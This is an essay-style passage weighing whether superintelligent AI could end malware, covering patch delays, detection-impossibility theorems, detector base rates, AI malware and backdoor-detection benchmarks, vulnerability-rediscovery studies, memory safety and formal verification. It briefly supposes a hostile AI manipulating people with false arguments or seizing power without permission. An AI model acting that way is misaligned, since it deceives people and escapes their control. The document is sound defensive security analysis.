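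It matters who was right, because a superintelligence would help with some of these obstacles more than others. Intelligence would help with unfinished research and most of the labour of rebuilding, and if those were the only obstacles, this exchange would favour the optimists. Old software is harder. A business may depend on a program whose author has retired, and on undocumented behaviour of that program, including some of its mistakes. An AI could infer much of that behaviour by watching the program run. But it could not know whether the accounts department relies on a quirk that appears once a year unless it waited for the end of the year or found someone who remembered. Asr also noted that users would still grant too many permissions and type passwords where they shouldn't, whatever anyone had proved about the code.

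Wei Dai had debated a similar question the year before with Nick Szabo, known for early ideas about digital money. Szabo held that if people could make computers as secure against malware as the best ciphers are against code-breakers, it would not matter how intelligent hostile software became. That is a high standard, because adding one binary digit to a cipher's secret key takes the user almost no extra work but doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so the defender can outpace any attacker who has to guess.

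Wei Dai (2012), in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, replied that cryptography was the only field of security in which the economics favoured the defender. He noted that Szabo's evidence for "virus-safe computing" was a 2004 report about Windows XP, and that eight years later malware could easily infect the newest operating systems. Even programs written for security, such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL, had contained flaws. He also doubted that anyone could define security without reference to people's goals. A hostile AI could use a brilliant but false argument to talk a person into serving its purposes without breaching that person's computer.

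### Thirty days out of a hundred

Friction, reluctant owners and old software all cause delays that faster thinking doesn't directly remove. Suppose that securing a machine against one flaw takes 100 days, with 30 spent finding the flaw and writing the patch, and 70 spent confirming, testing, approving and installing. An AI that thinks infinitely fast would cut the 30 days to zero, but the other 70 would remain, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast (100 divided by 70). Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it.

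The hospital scanner was a more extreme case, since nearly all of its delay came after the maintainer had released the patch.

An optimist would object that the example assumes intelligence speeds up two tasks and is useless for the rest. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also be good at persuasion. The 70 days might consist of 10 for confirming the flaw, 20 for testing the patch, 15 for approval and 25 for waiting until the owner installs it. A superintelligence could send a working demonstration with its report, so that nobody needed to spend time confirming the flaw. It could test the patch on thousands of simulated machines in 2 days. Managers who received much better evidence than usual might approve it in 5. The AI might also get the patch installed in 8 days by designing it so that the scanner stopped only briefly, and by explaining the danger to the technician in terms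 she cared about. The total would then be 15 days.

These numbers are as invented as the first set, but they show where the disagreement lies. The sceptic has to say which of the remaining days of delay a very capable and persuasive adviser couldn't eliminate. Some would clearly remain, because the hospital can't stop a scanner with a patient inside it, and a regulator may require a fixed period of trials whatever the evidence. Other delays last only because nobody has had the time or the skill to shorten them. People might also be right to resist the adviser, since a manager who approves whatever a persuasive AI recommends has stopped checking its work.

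The 70 days are also a delay that many repairs can share. If the AI finds 1,000 flaws in a program on the first morning, the maker can repair them all in a single release, and the owner can install it once. The 1,000 repairs might then take 70 days altogether, instead of the 70,000 days they would take one at a time, though testing such a large release would probably take longer than usual. Even the sceptic's arithmetic therefore allows for enormous progress within a few years, provided that old flaws make up most of the problem and programmers don't add new ones just as quickly. The arithmetic is a much stronger argument against promises of a solution in days.

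### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI in general will run into delays of this sort. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can advance very fast while adoption takes decades.

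Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, reorganised the work and trained people for it. This took about forty years. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because caution and regulation hold it back for good reasons. Hospitals and power grids, where malware can do some of its worst damage, are such places.

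They also reject the idea that a superintelligence would override such limits. They think an AI's power depends on both its capability and what people permit it to do, and that people can keep withholding permission. This will not convince someone who expects an AI to seize power without permission. The argument is stronger for an obedient system, which is what most optimists about viruses have in mind.

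Narayanan and Kapoor still think, as Schneier and Buterin do, that searching for flaws before release can favour defenders. Their argument is about how long the benefits take to spread. Electricity may be a poor guide to that, because factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild walls to use it, while a browser can download security fixes overnight.

Software developers have already taken up AI quickly for writing code. According to a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar, cited by Secure Code Warrior, AI is expected to account for 65 per cent of the code that developers submit by 2027. Anderson's economics would lead one to expect this, since a company keeps most of the gain from writing code faster but shares the gain from securing its old products with outsiders. If companies keep adopting AI for these reasons, it will add new code to the world's computers sooner than it repairs the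 existing code.

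## The mathematical limits of virus detection

Slow repairs would matter much less if a machine could recognise every malicious program before running it. The hospital could leave its scanner unpatched until October, because the scanner would block any malicious file. But in the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognise every malicious program without making mistakes. His proof doesn't depend on how clever the detector is, so it applies to a superintelligence too.

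### Cohen's proof

Cohen begins by assuming that someone has built a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and it returns "virus" if that program would infect others and "harmless" if it would not. A programmer who has D can then write a program, here called Contrary, with three instructions:

1. Run D on the text of Contrary.
2. If D returns "virus", stop.
3. If D returns "harmless", infect another program.

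If D returns "virus", Contrary stops without infecting anything, so it is harmless and D is wrong. If D returns "harmless", Contrary infects another program, so D is wrong. D must return one of these answers, and both are wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Contrary needs its own text to carry out the first instruction. It can get that text by reading its own file, as many viruses do when they copy themselves. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such self-reference is always possible, and Marion places that theorem at the core of the study of self-reproducing machines.

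Contrary also has to contain D or be able to call it. If D were a superintelligence that filled a data centre and outsiders couldn't call it, Contrary would need a data centre of its own and would be too large to hide in a file such as a fake invoice. Cohen's proof guarantees that a superintelligent detector would be wrong about some program, but not that anyone would ever encounter that program.

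### From viruses to all malware

Cohen's proof doesn't cover spyware, which need not copy itself, but an older and more general result does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if a question concerns what programs do, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly every time. One such question is whether a program will ever send a user's files to a stranger. Rice's result doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "send", which a simple text search can answer.

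In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), David Evans shows that a perfect virus detector is impossible. He starts with any program P and adds an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. Because P might already be a virus, he redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the files. The combined program then acts as a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that for every P.

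For example, P might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To determine whether the combined program is a virus, a detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. A superintelligence might manage that, but by Turing's result it would fail on some other P. Most users, though, would delete any program that contained an instruction to infect their files, whether or not that instruction would ever run.

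### One virus that defeats every exact detector

Cohen's proof shows that no single detector works for all viruses, but it leaves open the possibility that each virus has its own perfect detector. Cohen believed something similar, writing that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), IBM researchers Chess and White proved that this is false if the scheme is not allowed to raise false alarms.

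They define a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. This covers some worms, as well as viruses that overwrite other programs, but not viruses that insert themselves into a program and leave it working, which they left for a later paper. An algorithm detects the virus if, given any program, it finishes and correctly reports whether that program belongs to the family.

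Each member of their family has a slot that holds another program. A member first runs the program in its slot and stops if the result is "true". Otherwise it makes a copy of itself with a random program in the slot. Since the slot can hold any program, one possible copy holds the defenders' detector, set to examine that copy. This copy behaves as Contrary did, stopping if the detector flags it as a virus and spreading if not. The detector is therefore wrong about at least one program, even if its designers have a sample of the virus and understand every line.

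In Cohen's proof, the attacker sees the detector and then writes a program to defeat it, but here a single virus defeats every possible detector in advance. It needs an endless supply of random digits, although an appendix has a version that counts through all possible programs instead.

The virus would make a poor weapon, since a random program in the slot will seldom do anything sensible. A scanner could also catch it by flagging every program with this structure. It would wrongly flag only programs that look like the virus but fail to spread, and *An Undetectable Computer Virus* argues that no user would object to that. Cohen's claim about particular viruses therefore holds if the scanner is allowed some harmless false alarms.

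### Detection that takes too long

Real scanners mostly look for known viruses on a known type of computer, which is easier than judging every possible program. If the virus never changes, a scanner can find its pattern of length *M* in a program of length *N* in at most *N* + *M* steps. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis proved in 2003 that the task becomes far harder if the virus mutates and the scanner must always be right, even when the virus has a limited length.

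His proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true only when A is false and B is true.

Spinellis's virus carries a formula and a counter. Each new copy tries the next combination of values in the formula, adds one to the counter and records whether any combination has worked so far. A scanner might then find a program that looks like the last copy in the series, with its record set to "worked". That program descends from the virus only if the formula has a solution, so a scanner that is always right must determine whether the formula has one.

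Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every formula. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values. Most computer scientists doubt that a quick method exists, but nobody has ruled it out. If there is one, a superintelligence might find it and remove Spinellis's obstacle, but Cohen's would remain.

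A scanner that is allowed a few mistakes can also avoid the obstacle. Flagging every program of the virus's form, whatever the counter and the record contain, takes only time proportional to the program's length. Spinellis thought users would tolerate such a scanner as "good enough".

Spinellis was less sure that this would last. Mutating viruses leave scanners with shorter patterns to look for, and short patterns also turn up in innocent files. Scanners have to search data files too, because flaws like the one in the picture software let data run as a program. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte patterns, and an 18-gigabyte disk has about 18 billion places where one could start, so he expected such a disk, if full of compressed music, to contain any given pattern by chance.

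### Protection without perfect recognition

The theorems of Cohen and Rice assume unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a detector could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. Evans explains that this is useless in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no superintelligence could work through the states one by one.

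A better solution is to let the detector return "unsure" and have computers refuse to run programs that haven't been proved safe, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. This would block Contrary, which no one needs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, so programmers could still supply useful software with proofs of its safety. But users would lose every good program that lacked a proof, which at present is nearly all of them.

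Owners can also keep a list of approved programs. The computer calculates a short fingerprint of each program and runs only those whose fingerprints are on the list. This avoids Rice's theorem because it compares texts and doesn't predict behaviour. But Spinellis points out that the method must start from a clean system and can't judge software of unknown origin, so somebody has to decide what to approve. A patched program has a new fingerprint, so a hospital with a strict list would block its own security updates until someone added them. The list also wouldn't stop the malicious picture, which does its damage inside an approved viewer.

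Isolation limits what a program can reach. In Evans's extreme version, the program works on a temporary copy of the files, which the computer deletes when the program finishes. This would remove any infection, but it would also remove work the user wanted to keep, such as a newly typed letter. A more practical monitor would allow some changes and block others while the program ran. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a monitor could not be perfect. It only has to check each action as it happens, rather than predict everything the program might do.

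The difficulty is defining a malicious action. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the adverts on web pages, which might be malware, an ad blocker, or a trade-off that the computer's owner knowingly accepted.

### Cohen's restrictions and their costs

Cohen also looked for ways to stop viruses spreading without recognising them. He reasoned that a virus spreads widely when people share files, recipients can pass on what they receive, and computers can run what arrives as a program. Restricting any of the three limits the spread, but it also limits what users can do.

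If people share nothing, a virus cannot leave the machine where it starts. Cohen called this isolationism and thought it the only provably safe policy at the time, though it prevents people from using each other's work. An organisation can relax the policy by dividing its staff into groups that share only among themselves, so a virus can infect at most one group.

Military rules for protecting secrets don't have this effect, because they let information flow up to people with higher clearance, and a virus can go with it. Cohen demonstrated this with a virus that took 26 hours of computer time to develop and reached a higher security level without breaking any rule. A second set of rules can stop less trusted files from moving up, but if both sets divide people in the same way, nobody can write a program for the whole organisation.

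Limiting how far files can be passed on is less drastic than isolation. In one of Cohen's schemes, each file carries a count of how many times people have shared it, and the system blocks files above a set limit. With a limit of one, Anna can accept Ben's files without worrying about whom Ben trusts. However, a file made from several others takes the highest of their counts. If Ben copies a single figure from Carol's spreadsheet into his report, Anna can no longer open the report. Tracking exactly what influenced what is also NP-complete, so a real system would have to make cautious guesses. Cohen expected those guesses to block more and more legitimate files and push the system back towards isolation.

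The remaining option is to restrict what computers can do. A machine that can only display files cannot catch a virus, even from an infected file. Cohen thought this might suit fixed databases and mail, but not software development. The restriction has a drawback even for the hospital scanner, which has only one job, because nobody can patch a machine whose programs cannot be changed.

A superintelligence could reduce some of these drawbacks, though it would not eliminate them. It could examine a new program in seconds, so the approved list would keep up with what people want to run.

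### Rare malware and false alarms

Until most software comes with proofs or runs under strict rules, owners will depend on detectors that are usually right. The usefulness of these detectors depends on how rare malware is. Suppose a company has 10 million files, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of both malicious and harmless files. It catches about 100 malicious files and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and an analyst who spends ten minutes on each would need about 42 working weeks to check them all.

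In general, if a fraction *p* of files is malicious, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of malicious files and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. For half of this company's alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000 harmless files. No theorem rules out a superintelligence doing better than that on the files people actually have. Chess and White saw no reason to think that practical detection, even of their own virus, was impossible.

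### How well AI detects malware now

In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI system that takes a file apart and decides whether it is malicious (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a test on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automated tools could not classify. Of the files the system flagged, 89 per cent were malicious, but it found only 26 per cent of the malware. It flagged 4 per cent of the harmless files.

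These figures imply that more than half of the test files were malicious, which is why so few of the alarms were false. At the same rates, Project Ire would find 26 of the 100 malicious files in the company example and raise about 400,000 false alarms. Microsoft chose the test files because they were hard, so this estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary files. In an easier test on Windows drivers, the system found 83 per cent of the malicious files and flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

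Microsoft also notes that malware classification has no automatic way to check a verdict. Without an equivalent of a proof checker, a wrong verdict may go unnoticed until an expert reviews the file.

Small test sets can hide the same problem. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) compares machine-learning detectors on 269 malicious samples and 109 harmless ones. When the detector with the fewest false alarms flags a sample, it is correct 96.3 per cent of the time, but it still flags 10 of the 109 harmless samples. At that rate, it would raise more than 900,000 false alarms in the company example.

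Language models have trouble with harder cases. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors (hidden entrances for attackers) planted in genuine network programs, without access to the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of them. In one program it located the exact instructions that let an outsider run commands, but classified them as a normal feature. The models also wrongly reported problems in clean programs 28 per cent of the time. The testers wanted a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent, the same figure as in the company example.

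A later table, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists a version of GPT-5.2 that found 46 per cent of the backdoors with no false alarms. That is an improvement, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Establishing a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent with reasonable confidence would require testing about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, so stronger ones may already do better.

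Training a model for the task helps a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested whether a general language model could tell when attackers had tampered with the tools an AI agent was using. The model caught 73 per cent of the malicious sessions, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3 per cent. When false alarms were limited to 5 per cent, it caught only 0.7 per cent, because it had given so many sessions the same score that no cut-off could separate them. A model trained for the task caught 99.3 per cent within the same limit.

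Access to known examples helps too. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a language model classified 79.7 per cent of programs correctly on its own, and up to 98.4 per cent when the system could look up similar known code. Most of the few programs it missed were very small or ran only in memory, which left it little code to compare.

Commercial products do much better against the attacks their customers usually face. According to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), the best three products each stopped 99.8 per cent of 400 real cases. None of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business software, but a product could raise up to 49 false alarms on other clean programs and websites and still earn the laboratory's award.

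### Malware that its author has already tested

All these figures describe malware collected before the test, but an attacker can test new malware against the detector before releasing it. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen describes a scanner that looks for the number 1234567 on a program's first line, which an attacker defeats by using 123456 instead. If a detector reacts to unusual activity above some level, an attacker who knows that level can stay below it.

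If a detector catches 99 per cent of new variants, an attacker who can run it in private and make unrelated variants will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that passes. The attacker then releases only that variant, and the detector misses it on every victim's machine.

Defenders can make this harder by keeping the detector out of attackers' hands. Grabowski and colleagues expect criminals to adjust their malware until public AI models miss it, so they think defenders will need private ones. Cohen recommended using a variety of defences, because one virus could defeat everybody if everybody used the same defence. A superintelligence could combine these ideas by running a private detector that changed every day. Attackers would then have to guess what the detector looked for, and each wrong guess would give the defenders a sample to study.

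Cohen's theorem still lets researchers reject any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown, and Chess and White considered this its main practical use. The theorem applies equally to a claim made by a superintelligence. Optimists therefore have to give up the strictest meaning of "solved", in which defenders recognise every malicious program. But sceptics cannot use the theorems to show that malware will keep doing serious harm, because a detector that missed one malicious file in a trillion would be consistent with every theorem. A hospital that ran only approved programs, each in a sealed compartment, would be safe from Contrary without anyone classifying it. The staff would have to put up with the restrictions, and the software enforcing them would need to be free of flaws.

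## Whether software flaws can be exhausted or proved absent

A sealed compartment is itself software, and a flaw in it could let malware out. Holley answers that flaws are finite and machines can now find them all. Researchers were debating whether flaws are finite long before AI could search code, mostly because they wanted to know whether efforts to find them were making anyone safer.

A program can have a finite number of flaws and still have too many to find in practice. Searchers who find 100 a year would need three years to find 300 flaws, but 3,000 years to find 300,000.

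### Estimating what nobody has found

Two separate searches of the same program give a rough way to count the flaws that nobody has found. Biologists use the method for fish. They mark one catch, put the fish back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team finds *n*₁ flaws, a second team finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. The second team has then found a fraction *m*/*n*₁ of the first team's flaws. If it did about as well on all the program's flaws, the total is roughly

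*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are on both lists, the program has about 200 flaws, and the teams have found 150 of them. If only 2 are on both lists, the program has about 5,000, and the teams have found 198.

Overlap also affects how much a repair helps. Schneier's point that a patch denies a flaw to attackers forever matters most if attackers would otherwise have found that flaw. They probably would have found it in the program with 200 flaws, but might never have found it in the program with 5,000, where they still have thousands of others to look for.

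The estimate tends to be too low because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap between their lists, and both miss the hardest ones.

### Whether searching uses flaws up

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked for signs that searchers were depleting the supply of flaws. If they were, discoveries in any one version of a program should slow down. In the simplest model, searchers find a fixed share *b* of the remaining flaws each month, so a version that starts with *N* flaws yields about *Nb*e^(−*bt*) of them in month *t*. With 1,000 flaws and a share of 2 per cent, searchers would find about 20 in the first month and about 10 a month three years later. If discoveries don't slow down, the version must have so many flaws that finding some barely reduces the number left.

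Rescorla used a US government database, as it stood in May 2003, to examine four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 known flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He found no reliable slowdown in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in that rate.

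When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable records, discoveries did fall with age, halving about every two and a half years. The fitted curve implied a total of 1,521 flaws, so people would already have found more than nine-tenths of them. He distrusted this result because a program released in 2000 could not have produced a five-year-old flaw by 2003, so old flaws would look scarce in the pooled data even if many remained. The records were consistent with people having found almost all of the flaws or only a small fraction of them.

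His conclusion was uncomfortable for people who publish flaws. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Let *C*_pub be the harm attackers do once everyone knows about it, and *C*_priv the extra harm they do while only they know. Publishing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

*p*(*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub.

If the public harm is 100 and the private harm is 20, *p* has to exceed 83 per cent. If the stock of flaws is huge, *p* is close to zero, so Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks. He admitted that his data were poor and that he could not measure how hard people had been searching.

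The argument depends on different searchers finding different flaws. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that the bugs he found tended to be the ones that others found too. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test on better records and got a different answer. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced each flaw back to the version of the source code that introduced it. People reported 140 flaws in seven and a half years, and 62 per cent of those were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models they tried, the only one that fitted acceptably implied that searchers had found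 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40.

So the number of old flaws did shrink, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of them, in a system built by unusually careful developers. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had predicted a faster decline from less data, but later told readers to use the slower figures.

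A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, had few known flaws until 2014, when researchers disclosed a disastrous one called Heartbleed. OpenSSL's developers then did far more work and had found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, noticed a similar link between effort and results in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software. The number of people writing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

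The longest record of this kind is in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, where Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time. But newly added code did not reliably contain fewer flaws, so the improvement came from repairing old code rather than from programmers making fewer mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the fall is also partly an illusion, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions.

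### How often two searchers find the same flaw

At RAND, an American research organisation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured overlap directly in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a single anonymous firm, according to The Intercept (2017).

The flaws behind these exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. About a quarter stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. The Intercept reports that severe flaws came to light no sooner than minor ones, and flaws in widely used programs no sooner than flaws in obscure ones. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the firm's stock. CyberScoop reports 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years.

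The fish method uses the yearly figure to give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the firm's flaws in a year, and found the same share of all other flaws, then the total was about 17 times the number publicly discovered in a year. This estimate is probably too high, because a firm that wants its exploits to stay secret would choose flaws that others are unlikely to find.

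Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that the data are few and may not be typical. The data record how often flaws became public, but not how often a rival spy agency found them and kept them secret. People in the trade also disagreed with the figures. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average exploit lasted about a year and none lasted more than three.

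Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in a larger set of over 2,600 flaws. At least two parties had independently found 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall, 10.8 per cent of those in Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent of those in its Android phone system. For those two products, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. This timing suggests that searchers often follow the same leads, which would make the stock of flaws look smaller than it is.

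Even in Android, nearly four-fifths of the flaws had only one known finder. So when humans did most of the searching, defenders usually repaired flaws that no other known searcher had found.

### Firefox and NOVA

The search for software flaws expanded greatly in 2026. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found, then 271 in Firefox 150 that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Shi and colleagues had collected 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine years, or about 180 a year. At that rate, Mythos Preview found roughly eighteen months' worth in one evaluation.

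The slow decline measured in the older studies was only in the flaws that people and fuzzers could find. A better searcher then found many more in the same program, and the earlier counts had given no sign of them.

The drop from 271 flaws to the 81 that OpenAI's model found in November does not show that the number of remaining flaws is falling. The November search used a different model, perhaps with a different amount of computing, on a browser that had gained months of new code. No one can apply the fish method either, because Mozilla had already repaired the 271 flaws, so they could not appear on the second list.

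A better test would have two models search the same old version of Firefox independently. Suppose one found 271 flaws and the other 250. If 240 flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 280, and Holley would be nearly right about that version. If only 25 appeared on both, the estimate would be about 2,700. The lower estimate could still be too low, because models trained on similar material may miss the same flaws.

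Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much broader search using NOVA, an automated system it built that read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* reports that NOVA found 14,090 flaws, only 85 of which matched anything in the public record. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

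An overlap of 0.6 per cent suggests an enormous stock of flaws. But outsiders cannot yet check the vendor's count, because Unit 42 has not named the projects, published standard identifiers for the flaws or said when it told the maintainers. NOVA's own validation process confirmed the findings, and any false ones it missed would match nothing in the public record, which would lower the overlap. The overlap may also be low because few other people had searched many of the projects.

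The findings are also unevenly spread, with more than half coming from groups of software that together contained fewer than 100 projects. One mistake can produce several findings. NOVA recorded 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs use, and 4,141 cases in which a program's own code could reach one of those flaws. These cases matter to the people who run the programs, but they are not all separate mistakes.

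The kinds of flaw may be more informative than the number. Only 8 per cent belonged to the categories that fuzzing finds well, such as memory errors. Most of the rest never crash a program. In a typical case, a website checks who a visitor is but not whether that visitor is allowed to see the page. Google's free fuzzing service had helped people find and fix more than 10,000 flaws by August 2023, so fuzzing may have removed many of the flaws it can detect and left the others in place. But part of the difference arises because many programming languages prevent most memory errors.

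Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, repeated an unsourced social-media claim that 3 per cent of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. This is weak evidence. One of his readers replied that it was good news, since the flaws had probably been there all along and people were now fixing them faster than ever. That is plausible for old code, but a rising count of discoveries does not by itself show whether the number of remaining flaws is falling or growing.

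### Code that keeps changing

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) point out that even repairs can introduce new flaws. A defender with enough resources could plausibly find every flaw in today's version of Firefox, but would have to keep searching as Mozilla changed it.

AI has made software flaws harder to exhaust by writing so much code. At the rates in Secure Code Warrior's tests, a million new lines would contain about 240 flaws if the least error-prone model wrote them and 3,660 if the most error-prone did. A search that removed 271 flaws would offset those in about 1.1 million lines of the first model's code, but in only 74,000 lines of the second's.

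These rates come from small, unreviewed applications, so they are poor evidence about a browser whose developers check every change. Nobody seems to have measured how fast AI both adds and removes flaws in the same body of software. The balance probably differs between companies. One that searches every change for flaws before release could keep their number close to zero however much code it writes, whereas a small business that asks a model for a booking system and puts it online the same day adds flaws that no one is looking for.

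### Removing a whole kind of mistake

Programmers can also choose tools that make certain mistakes impossible or nearly impossible. A memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, stops a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. If the maintainer of the picture software had used one, the oversized picture would have caused an error message or a crash but could not have overwritten the neighbouring memory.

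Google reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 and below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws increased.

Google achieved most of this without rewriting its old code. It mainly wrote new code in safer languages and kept repairing the old code as before. Its engineers explain that flaws are concentrated in recent code, because people have had years to find those in older code. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. This supports Ozment and Schechter against Rescorla, at least for a product that a large company constantly searches for flaws.

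In 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++ code. The estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the difference is clearly large.

Writing a website in Rust does not prevent it from showing one patient another patient's records. Most of NOVA's findings were flaws of this kind, in which the program correctly follows instructions that are themselves wrong.

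### The proof of seL4

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of mistake. The best-known example is seL4, a verified kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides what memory and devices each program may use. A flaw in it can defeat every compartment built on top of it, so it makes sense to verify the kernel first.

In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof about the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel. They wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do in response to every request, then proved, with a program checking each step, that the code never does anything the description does not allow. The code therefore never crashes or overruns its memory. Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces the limits its owner sets, so a program cannot change another program's data without permission.

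The team had already found 16 defects by testing and using the kernel. The work on the proof uncovered another 144.

Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 11, plus about nine more for methods and tools that later projects could reuse. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines, so a similar proof for it would take about 50,000 person-years even if the effort grew only in proportion to size. The amount of work required helps to explain why the proof-carrying systems that Wei Dai and asr discussed did not become common.

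A small verified kernel can still protect large unverified programs, as an American military research project showed with an unmanned helicopter. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on the seL4 kernel and gave professional attackers control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux and handled the camera. The attackers could crash their own compartment but could not break out of it to affect the flight. If a hospital scanner were built this way, a malicious file might disable its picture viewer without stopping the scanning.

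### Proofs written by AI

Most of the work on seL4 went into finding proofs, the task that Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Tegmark, Sergiu Bursuc and others gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The best success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed to automate much of the proof, 44 per cent in a verification system for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, which automates less.

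On an older set of Dafny problems, where the program was given and only the proof was missing, AI's success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Much stronger models have come out since then, so these rates understate what AI can do now.

The problems were much smaller than a kernel, and each came with a specification that someone else had written. The proof of a large system involves thousands of statements that depend on one another, and a change to the code can break many of them. Still, a machine could do this work without tiring, and failed attempts would use only computing time. If AI reduced the labour a thousandfold, the 50,000 person-years for Linux would become 50, which a large company could easily afford.

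### What a proof leaves open

The specification can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had proved important security properties of the handshake by which a phone and a Wi-Fi router agree on a secret key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make the phone reinstall the same key, which reset the encryption and exposed messages. The proof remained correct, because it did not cover when or how often a device should install the key. A superintelligence would think of more such cases than people do, but it would still need to know what the devices' owners wanted.

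Verified code also relies on software that nobody has verified. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for running programs across many computers and reported 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the code that connected the verified parts to the rest of the machine. None was in what the proofs covered.

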